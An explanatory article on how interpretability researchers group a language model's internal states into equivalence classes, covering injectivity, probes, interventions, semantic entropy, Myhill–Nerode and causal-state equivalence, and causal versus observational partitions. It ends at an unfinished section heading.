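# When Internal States of an AI Model Can Be Treated as the Same in Interpretability Research

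## Background: internal states, equivalence relations and interventions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model computes between its input and its output. A language model predicts how a text continues, and its intermediate results are long vectors of numbers, one for each layer at each position in the text. No one can describe them all individually, so researchers group them and treat each group as a single internal state, such as "the model is about to name Paris" or "the text so far has an open bracket". In doing so, they judge that the differences within each group do not matter for their purpose.

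### From a text to a next-token distribution

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and each layer then computes an updated vector at every token position. An activation, or internal state, is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input.

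A transformer layer has two parts. Attention combines information from different token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as

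$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream is the running sum. After any layer, it equals the embeddings plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far.

In the decoder-only models that most of this research concerns, attention at a position covers only that position and earlier ones. Only the activation at the last position therefore depends on the whole prompt, and the model computes its prediction from that one vector. After the final layer L, the probabilities for the next token are

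$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L(x))\big).$$

Here "norm" brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix U has one row per vocabulary token and turns the vector into one score per token. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

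### Equivalence relations and partitions

Take five prompts, and suppose that a model completes them all correctly.

| Prompt | Most probable next token | Fact the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A. The capital of France is | Paris | capital of France |
| B. France has its capital in | Paris | capital of France |
| C. The Eiffel Tower stands in | Paris | site of the Eiffel Tower |
| D. The capital of Italy is | Rome | capital of Italy |
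| E. The Colosseum stands in | Rome | site of the Colosseum |

At any given layer, each prompt yields one activation at its last token, so there are five states to group. Under one possible rule, two states match if the most probable next token is the same for both. This rule is reflexive (every state matches itself), symmetric (if X matches Y, then Y matches X) and transitive (if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z). A rule with all three properties is an equivalence relation. Its classes are the groups of matching states, here {A, B, C} and {D, E}. The classes form a partition, which means that every state belongs to exactly one class.

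Another rule counts two states as the same if their prompts ask for the same fact. It gives {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}. This partition is finer than the first: a finer partition splits classes of a coarser one and never joins states that the coarser one separates. Sorting the prompts into questions about capitals and questions about landmarks gives {A, B, D} and {C, E}, which is neither finer nor coarser than the first partition. It joins A and D, whose next tokens differ, and separates A from C, whose next tokens are the same.

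Which partition to use depends on the purpose. The coarser one is enough if the goal is only to predict the next word. A researcher who wants to change the model's answer about the French capital without changing its answer about the Eiffel Tower's location needs the finer one, because the coarser one puts A and C in the same class.

For any function f, the rule "f has the same value for both states" defines an equivalence relation, because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Much of the work in grouping states is choosing f.

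### Why exact equality joins almost nothing

The strictest choice of f is the activation itself, which puts two prompts in the same class only if the model computes exactly the same vector for both. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, any two different prompts have different final-layer activations at the last token with probability one. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. All components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common choices such as the GELU activation function satisfy. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. A map that never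 sends two different inputs to the same output is called injective, so the result is usually summarized as language models being "almost surely injective".

The proof starts from the squared distance between the activations of two fixed prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with zero volume. Constructing one setting that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. Randomly initialized weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient steps cannot map a region of positive volume into that set. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

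Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose activations are the same to within one millionth. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Their recovery algorithm exactly reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations at all positions in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

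It is less settled how far the proof applies in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that GPT-2 meets all the conditions. But according to von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, the guarantee does not cover several common training practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates, and networks with the non-smooth ReLU activation function also fall slightly outside it. For many real models, the searches are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two findings are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations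 still vary finely, while rounding the activations forces them onto a coarse grid, where nearby activations can become identical.

Requiring outputs to match exactly separates prompts as finely as requiring activations to match exactly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the same proof extends to the next-token distribution, with the same assumptions and the same caveat that real computers store numbers at finite precision. Different prompts almost surely give different distributions, however small the difference. Grouping prompts by "same activation" or "same distribution" therefore produces the finest possible partition, with one class per prompt. A researcher learns no more from this partition than from a list of the prompts, so a useful grouping must ignore some differences.

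All this concerns the map from prompts to activations. The layers themselves, as maps from vectors to vectors, can send different inputs to the same output, which is why *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only when their inputs are restricted. For example, standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same constant to every entry does not change the result. Two real prompts almost surely never produce last-layer vectors that differ only by such a constant, because their output distributions would then be identical, but a researcher can easily create such a pair by editing activations by hand.

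### Why "close enough" is not an equivalence relation

The obvious way to relax exact equality is to allow a tolerance. Suppose three states give the token "Paris" probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and a researcher counts states as the same if these probabilities differ by at most 0.10. The second state matches both the first and the third, because each gap is 0.08, but the first and third differ by 0.16 and do not match. The rule is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so it does not divide the states into classes. A class containing the second state would have to include both the first and the third, which the rule does not count as the same.

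One fix is to cluster the states with an algorithm that groups them by how they are distributed in the data. This gives a true partition, but its boundaries depend on the algorithm, its settings and the sample, so adding prompts can move an existing state into a different class. An algorithm that links every matching pair puts all three states in one class. It would also put 0.10 and 0.90 in the same class if a long enough chain of small steps connected them.

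Fixed bins do not depend on the sample. With edges at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the first two states share a bin and the third is in a different one. However, the edges are arbitrary. These edges separate 0.599 from 0.601 but group 0.50 with 0.599. Moving them to 0.47, 0.57 and 0.67 groups the second state with the third instead of the first.

A researcher can also choose a reference state and put every state within the tolerance of it into one class. Choosing the middle state puts all three in the class, even though the first and third don't match each other, while choosing the first excludes the third. Two members of such a class can be up to twice the tolerance apart, and the states outside it may have nothing in common. If there are several reference states, the researcher also needs a rule for assigning states that are within the tolerance of more than one.

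Researchers may instead accept overlapping groups, here {0.50, 0.58} and {0.58, 0.66}. The middle state then belongs to both groups, so "the class of the middle state" has no definite meaning, and any later step that assumes a partition fails. Researchers who report a grouping should state both the tolerance and the repair, because the three probabilities above gave three different partitions under the same tolerance.

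### Reading a state and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. Each activation vector h has a label, such as whether the prompt concerns France, and training finds a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover it. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, because a flexible enough classifier can score well by fitting noise.

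Injectivity limits what a probing result means. If the activation uniquely determines the prompt, then every property of the prompt is in principle recoverable from the activation, including whether the third word has an even number of letters. A probe's success is therefore interesting because it shows that a simple readout is enough to recover the property. A probe's failure, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, does not show that the information is missing.

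A swap, or interchange intervention, tests whether an activation influences the model's output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores an activation vector. During a run on a second prompt, the researcher replaces the vector at a chosen layer and position with the stored one, lets the run finish, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Suppose the vector from the last token of D ("The capital of Italy is") replaces its counterpart in a run on A ("The capital of France is"). If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the vector at that layer and position carried the information that determined which city the model named.

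The result of this swap depends on where it is made. In the final layer it is guaranteed to work, because the model computes the whole output distribution from that one vector. In an early layer the answer may stay Paris, because attention in later layers can still use the information at the position of "France". Swapping states within an equivalence class should leave the output the same by whatever measure defines the class, though how to score such swaps is a separate question.

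What a researcher can read from a state and what the model uses are thus separate matters. Later layers may never draw on a property that a probe decodes perfectly. One test removes the probe's direction w from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and checks whether behaviour changes. A change suggests that the model used the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else along the way. If nothing changes, the question stays open, because the model may hold the same information in another form or place.

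*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the distinction a geometric form. An activation is in effect a lossless copy of the user's text, yet the prediction need not respond equally to movement in every direction of activation space. The Fisher information matrix measures that response:

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\nabla_h \log p(y\mid h)\,\nabla_h \log p(y\mid h)^\top\big].$$

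For a small step δ away from h, ½ δᵀF_xδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions at h and h + δ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A grouping based on a probe may separate states along directions in which this quantity is close to zero. The probe could then easily distinguish the classes, but the differences between them would have almost no effect on the next token, though they could still affect later ones.

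### Steps in grouping states

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses, with a return to the earlier steps when a test fails. Grouping states follows the same cycle but needs more decisions along the way:

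1. Fix the layer, the token position and the set of prompts. A grouping that holds for prompts about capitals may fail on arithmetic.
2. Decide what counts as the same. This means choosing an output measure, such as the top token, the full distribution or the meaning of the answer, and a horizon, the number of further steps of behaviour to compare.
3. Write the rule down and check that it is transitive. If it is not, choose a repair and accept its cost.
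4. Check that the members of each class have the same downstream effect, so that the class can stand in for any of them.
5. Test the grouping with swaps, both within classes and between them.
6. If there is no hypothesis to start from, search the activations for groups, and then put those groups through the same checks.
7. Compare the classes with the true states of the process that generated the data, where someone knows them, or with the classes of another model.
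8. Look for cases that a safety evaluation must tell apart and that the grouping has merged.

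## Deciding which differences in behaviour count

A behavioural grouping treats two states as the same when the model behaves the same way from both. A researcher defines the grouping by choosing an output measure for comparing outputs and a horizon, which is the number of further steps to compare. Two states can belong to the same class under one choice and to different classes under another, and both groupings can be correct.

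### Output measures

Suppose a model can begin its answer with one of three tokens, and two states give these tokens the probabilities

$$P=(0.60,\;0.39,\;0.01),\qquad Q=(0.60,\;0.01,\;0.39).$$

The top token is the same, and so is its probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is nevertheless large:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}=0.39\ln 39-0.01\ln 39\approx 1.39\ \text{nats}.$$

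A nat is the unit of divergence calculated with the natural logarithm. For scale, the divergence is also 1.39 nats when P gives a token a probability of 1 and Q gives it 0.25.

A logit is a token's score before the softmax, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The difference between the first and second tokens' logits is ln(0.60/0.39) ≈ 0.43 under P and ln(0.60/0.01) ≈ 4.09 under Q.

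| Output measure | Are P and Q the same? |
|---|---|
| Top token | Yes |
| Logit difference, first token against second | No: 0.43 and 4.09 |
| Full distribution | No: 1.39 nats apart |
| Meaning, if the tokens begin "Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "It is Paris" | Yes |
| Meaning, if the tokens are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" | No |
| Judge's verdict on those three cities, correct or incorrect | Yes: 60% correct in both |

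A large divergence can thus reflect just a preference for one wording over another. The top token can also change when the divergence is tiny. The distributions (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) are less than 0.00001 nats apart, yet software that always picks the most probable token would print different words.

The logit difference suits experiments with two candidate answers, such as Paris and Rome, because it detects shifts between them that are too small to change the top token. But it ignores every other token. The distribution (0.060, 0.039, 0.901) has the same logit difference between its first two tokens as P, even though the third token has about 90% of the probability. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found a related problem when they tried to predict a model's errors from the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. On CoQA, a set of questions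 about given passages, the gap predicted errors barely better than chance. They suggest this is because the gap doesn't show how large the two probabilities are, and because it was often similar whether the two answers meant the same thing or different things.

KL divergence covers all the tokens, but different prompts almost never produce identical distributions, so in practice it needs a tolerance. Matching within a KL tolerance is neither symmetric nor transitive. For example, the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51 nats, but it is 0.37 nats in the other direction, so under a tolerance of 0.4 the two distributions match in only one direction.

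A judge, either a person or another model, gives each answer one label, such as "correct" or "harmful", so having the same label is an equivalence relation on answers. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) considers a relation of this kind, in which two texts are equivalent if a language model gives them identical scores, before turning to a stand-alone measure of shared meaning. The corresponding rule for states compares how often each label occurs among the answers each state produces.

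The resulting classes can change with the judge's criterion. Kuhn and colleagues scored answers to questions from the CoQA dataset under several definitions of "correct". Under a loose word-overlap rule, 82% of the answers counted as correct, compared with 65% under exact matching. On TriviaQA, the same change lowered the share from 51% to 39%.

### Grouping answers by meaning

No fixed list of meanings exists into which a researcher could sort answers, so the groups have to come from comparing answers with each other. The overview *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, the foundational method of this kind. It measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings, in three steps:

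1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each logically implies the other. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a smaller model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, makes the comparison in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and compute the entropy of the groups:

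$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x).$$

In step 2, the classifier takes each answer together with the question as input. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it is a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

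Some providers do not reveal the probabilities of answers. For such models, researchers use the share of samples in each group instead, a version that McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trace to work of 2024. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90\ \text{nats}.$$

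It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if no two did.

A high uncertainty value suggests that the answer may be wrong. Researchers measure how well these values identify wrong answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen right one. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and entropy over strings, adjusted for length, reached 0.80. Semantic entropy cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero.

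For a researcher who groups internal states, the groups of answers are more useful than the entropy. Two prompts match in meaning if their answers spread over the same meanings in the same proportions. The entropy is much coarser because it depends only on the proportions. A prompt answered "Paris" six times, "Lyon" three times and "Nice" once has the same entropy as one answered "Rome" six times, "Milan" three times and "Turin" once.

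Ten answers may also miss some groups. McCabe and colleagues compared entropies from small samples with entropies from 100 answers and found that the small-sample values were too low on average. To correct for this, they borrow methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. One method estimates the number of groups as kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of groups seen, n the number of answers and f₁ the number of groups seen only once. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, it gives 3 × 10/9 ≈ 3.3, a hint that there may be a fourth meaning.

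### Where mutual entailment fails to be transitive

Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier's judgements of it may not be. The classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order of comparison. Kuhn and colleagues report that they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs.

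In an invented example, reordering the same ten answers changes the entropy from 0 to 0.67. Asked when a bridge opened, a model answers "at the end of 1931" four times, "around New Year 1932" twice and "at the beginning of 1932" four times. Suppose the classifier judges the New Year answer equivalent to each of the other two, but does not judge those two equivalent to each other. The procedure compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If a New Year answer comes first, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0. Otherwise, they form groups of six and four, and the entropy is 0.67.

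Comparing with one representative is still common, for example in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). It saves time, and Kuhn and colleagues justify it by saying that sameness of meaning is transitive, but the classifier's judgements are not guaranteed to be transitive.

*HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, groups all answers connected by a chain of mutual entailments. The order no longer matters, and the bridge answers form a single group unless a separate check for contradictions prevents this. However, answers at opposite ends of a long chain may mean different things. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it and at least one member entail each other, and a second algorithm then breaks up the larger groups. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* instead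 uses spectral clustering to remove the judge's errors, dividing the answers based on all the pairwise judgements at once.

Other methods replace entailment with numerical similarity. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, exceeds 0.75. Like the tolerances for probabilities, this criterion is not transitive. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) objects to hard groups because they discard degrees of similarity, and lists measures that use pairwise similarities without forming groups. These measures can improve an uncertainty score, but they cannot define classes of states because they do not produce a partition.

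### How much the groups depend on the judge

Even when a rule is transitive, the results depend on who or what applies it. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples for each of their two datasets and found that the classifier judging whether answers meant the same thing was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a high sampling temperature, which makes the answers more random, its accuracy fell to 61%. Many of those answers were nonsensical mixtures of words from the passage, and it is unclear what grouping them by meaning would involve.

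McCabe and colleagues compared several methods of grouping answers by meaning with human groupings, using questions that have many correct answers. When the human annotator found more than one meaning among the answers to a question, an NLI classifier matched the annotator's judgment on 85% of pairs and a language model on 84%. When the annotator found only one meaning, the figures were 89% and 80%. Grouping by vector distance depended heavily on the chosen radius. For questions whose answers had several meanings, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered agreement from 82% to 66%.

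A rule based on meaning does not always beat a cruder one. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with entailment on two question sets. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relies on agreement between answers, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% were clearly wrong. But the comparisons between methods changed by no more than 0.4 points across the full set of experiments.

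If the judge wrongly splits the group of six answers in the earlier example into three and three, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31. If it instead wrongly merges the groups of three and one, the entropy falls to 0.67. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language-model judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy and mostly erred by separating long-winded refusals that belonged together. Such splits raise the entropy while small samples lower it, so the two errors can offset each other and leave a plausible total.

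Some of the disagreement about whether one answer entails another comes from the task itself, so a better classifier cannot remove all the uncertainty. The strict rule for grouping answers depends on the line between entailment and neutral, and *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that human annotators agree much less often on neutral pairs than on entailment or contradiction. Researchers also use different classifiers to compute semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, keeps the standard formula but uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations. A report of semantic classes should therefore name the entailment model as well as the grouping rule.

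Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for the same quantity in the model's activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, a 2024 method that aims to provide the signal with less compute while keeping it useful for detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues also mention this work, but add that internal signs of truthfulness proved hard to generalise in other analyses. Semantic Energy, a 2025 method discussed in *From Tokens to Semantics*, still sorts sampled answers into classes, which it combines with the model's logits.

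A probe trained to predict semantic entropy gets its labels from a judge's grouping of answers by meaning, so it learns the judge's errors too. It also returns only one number per state, so two states can get the same score when the model is equally uncertain about entirely different questions.

### Horizon and Myhill–Nerode equivalence

Two states may produce the same next token but different tokens later. Automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines, describes exactly how looking further ahead changes which states are grouped together. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and reads one token at a time. Its current state and the token it reads determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in one of them after reading the last token.

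Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009), in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm*, define two states p and q as equivalent if

$$p\cdot u\in F \iff q\cdot u\in F\quad\text{for every sequence } u,$$

where p·u is the state that the automaton reaches from p after reading u, and F is the set of accepting states. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence: no continuation, however long, leads to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. The k-step version considers only continuations of up to k tokens.

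The same idea applies to a set L of valid texts even when no automaton is given. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) calls two beginnings w and v equivalent if, for every continuation z, wz is in L exactly when vz is. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that some finite automaton recognises L if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings. In the language of balanced brackets, "((" and "()((" are equivalent because both have two brackets left to close. Each number of unclosed brackets gives a separate class, so there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton recognises the language.

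A chain of six states shows how the horizon matters. The only token moves the automaton from state i to state i + 1 until it reaches state 6, where it stays. State 6 is the only accepting state.

| Horizon k | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6} |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |

After three tokens, the automaton is in state 4 if it started in state 1, and in state 5 if it started in state 2. Neither 4 nor 5 is accepting, so states 1 and 2 agree on every test of up to three tokens. The fourth token distinguishes them, because it takes the automaton from 4 to 5 in the first case and from 5 to 6, which is accepting, in the second.

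Extending the horizon can split classes but never join them, because a longer horizon includes all the shorter tests. Not every long sequence has to be tested, because states p and q are equivalent at horizon k + 1 exactly when they are equivalent at horizon k and, for every token a, p·a and q·a are also equivalent at horizon k. If moving from horizon k to k + 1 splits no classes, no longer horizon will split them either.

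The last fact limits how many steps any automaton can need. An automaton with n states, some accepting and some not, starts with two classes at horizon 0. Every step before the process stops adds at least one class, and there can be at most n classes, so at most n − 2 steps are needed. The six-state chain needs all four, but Bassino and colleagues prove that, for automata drawn uniformly at random, the average number of steps grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

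If the horizon is too short, the merged classes also can't serve as states of a smaller machine. At horizon 3, states 1 and 2 share a class. Reading one token moves the automaton from state 1 to state 2, or from state 2 to state 3. States 2 and 3 are in different classes, so the class {1, 2} has no single successor. Full Myhill–Nerode equivalence avoids this problem because equivalent states stay equivalent after reading the same token, a property called right invariance. Merging the states within each class gives the unique smallest automaton that accepts the same sequences.

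None of these guarantees carries over directly to tests on a language model, because a researcher does not know the model's n and can try only a sample of continuations. If a partition stays the same when the horizon grows from ten tokens to twenty, that is some evidence of stability, but the theorem's conclusion requires a complete test of every next token.

In a transformer, the final-layer vector at the last position determines the next-token distribution, but later predictions also depend on activations at earlier positions and layers. A researcher who looks beyond the next token is therefore comparing the futures of whole prompts. Each activation can be assigned its prompt's class, since two prompts almost never share an activation. That class describes what happens after the prompt, but it does not show that the activation alone causes it.

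### Histories with the same distribution over futures

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations, where an automaton only accepts or rejects them. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, has the corresponding equivalence relation. Two histories h and h′, meaning two sequences of tokens so far, are equivalent if

$$\Pr(\text{future}\mid h)=\Pr(\text{future}\mid h')$$

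for every possible future. The classes are the causal states of the process. Their k-step version compares the distributions over the next k tokens.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who knows the pattern but starts at an unknown point has to infer the current position. Three histories lead to the same prediction for the next token, 0 or 1 with equal probability, but to different predictions for the next two tokens.

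| Tokens seen | Probability that the next token is: 0, 1, R | Next two: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The second column gives the position in the pattern, so "R" means that the random token comes next. After 0, 1 the observer knows that the position is R, because a random token followed by the fixed 0 cannot produce that pair. The token after the random one must then be 0. All three histories merge at a horizon of one and separate at a horizon of two.

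The second column gives belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the process. Belief states and causal states often coincide, but if two hidden states have identical futures, different beliefs about which one the process is in lead to the same causal state. Shai and colleagues found that trained transformers can represent belief states differently even when their next-token predictions are equal, so known processes are a useful check on a model's own grouping.

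### Testers with limited memory and time

Both Myhill–Nerode equivalence and causal states assume a tester who can examine every future. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, March 2026), a single-author preprint, studies what remains of this kind of equivalence when the tester's memory and time are limited. The tester interacts with a finite process with hidden states for T steps, taking an action and receiving an observation at each step. The tester is a controller with at most m internal nodes. Its current node determines the next action, or the probability of each action, and the observation determines the next node.

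Fix a family Π of such controllers. The distance between two histories of equal length is the largest difference that any controller in the family can produce:

$$d^{\Pi}(h,h')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} W_1\big(P^{\pi}(\text{future observations}\mid h),\;P^{\pi}(\text{future observations}\mid h')\big).$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Two histories are equivalent if d is zero, which means that the distribution of observations is the same after both under every controller in Π. This rule is transitive, unlike one that allows differences up to a tolerance.

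Nixon's main theorem is that merging equivalent histories gives a well-defined smaller process that no controller in the family can distinguish from the original. This process has the fewest classes of any such process built from histories, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Each family therefore has its own correct partition. Removing controllers from a family either leaves the partition the same or makes it coarser, because it can only remove ways of telling histories apart.

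The choice of controllers can greatly affect how many histories count as different. Nixon compares two kinds of controller in Tiger, a standard planning problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Flexible controllers may change their rule from step to step, while fixed controllers must apply the same rule throughout. Over four steps, the flexible controllers separate the 31 possible histories into 16 classes and the fixed ones into 11. Over ten steps, the flexible controllers separate the 2,047 possible histories into 1,024 classes and the fixed ones into 56. In three small navigation problems, however, both kinds of controller produce the same classes.

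Choosing actions at random can also reveal a difference between histories. In one of Nixon's constructions, a controller that always takes action A does not distinguish two histories, and neither does one that always takes action B. A controller that chooses between A and B by a coin flip does, because one observation is then possible only after the first history and another only after the second. A test suite that runs each fixed strategy separately would therefore treat the two histories as the same.

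The merged process also preserves only what the tester can observe. If the controllers may change their rule from step to step, the expected value of any objective that depends only on actions and observations stays exactly the same. Tiger's usual reward also depends on which door hides the tiger, which is not part of the record of actions and observations, so Nixon's theorem gives no exact guarantee for it. Planning on the merged process still lost no reward in the small Tiger cases that Nixon tested. The computation required by the exact method grows exponentially with the horizon.

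These results apply to finite processes whose rules the researcher knows. A deployed language model is not such a process, but the results still show that a claim that two states are the same is incomplete until the researcher specifies what the tester can observe (the output measure), for how long (the horizon), and which prompts the tester can try. States that one tester cannot tell apart will also look the same to a tester with only some of the same tests, but a tester with more tests may be able to distinguish them. For example, two states may produce the same top tokens after a fixed list of follow-up questions, yet differ for a user who chooses each question based on the last answer.

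All these testers use only the model's inputs and outputs. A researcher with access to the activations can also change a state directly, and grouping states by the effects of such changes can separate states that no conversation with the model would distinguish.

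## Grouping by causal effect and when a merged class is well defined

An activation can predict a model's answer without affecting it, just as a barometer predicts rain even though moving its needle by hand does not change the weather. Grouping states by what follows when they occur naturally can therefore produce a different partition from grouping them by what follows when researchers set them directly.

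### States that predict and states that cause

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define both partitions for images and a behaviour T that an image may trigger, such as a person's response. Hidden variables may influence both the image and the behaviour, in which case they are called confounders. Two images i and j are in the same class of the observational partition if

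$$P(T\mid I=i)=P(T\mid I=j),$$

and in the same class of the causal partition if

$$P(T\mid \mathrm{man}(I=i))=P(T\mid \mathrm{man}(I=j)).$$

Here man(I = i) means that an experimenter changes the image to i and leaves everything else alone. Writing h for the values of the hidden variables, the two probabilities are

$$P(T\mid I=i)=\sum_h P(T\mid i,h)\,P(h\mid i),\qquad P(T\mid \mathrm{man}(I=i))=\sum_h P(T\mid i,h)\,P(h).$$

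They differ only in the last factor. Someone who sees an image learns something about the hidden variables that produced it, but an experimenter who chose the image does not, so in the experiment the hidden variables keep their ordinary probabilities.

In the running example of Chalupka and colleagues, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first coin is on and a horizontal bar if the second is on. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and, directly, on the first coin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the behaviour has a probability of 0.10, plus 0.40 if the image has a horizontal bar, plus 0.30 if the first coin is on.

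| Image | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when an experimenter inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The vertical bar separates classes in the observational partition because it indicates that the first coin is on, but it does not separate classes in the causal partition because drawing a vertical bar on an image does not turn the coin.

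In a language model, the rest of the prompt can be the confounder. An early-layer activation at the end of "The capital of France is" may predict the answer "Paris" even though swapping it for another activation can leave the answer unchanged. Grouping such activations by the answer that follows them would separate states that have the same effect on the answer.

Both partitions also depend on which outcome is being considered. Chalupka and colleagues point out that a barometer reading does not cause the weather but may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

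### The causal coarsening theorem

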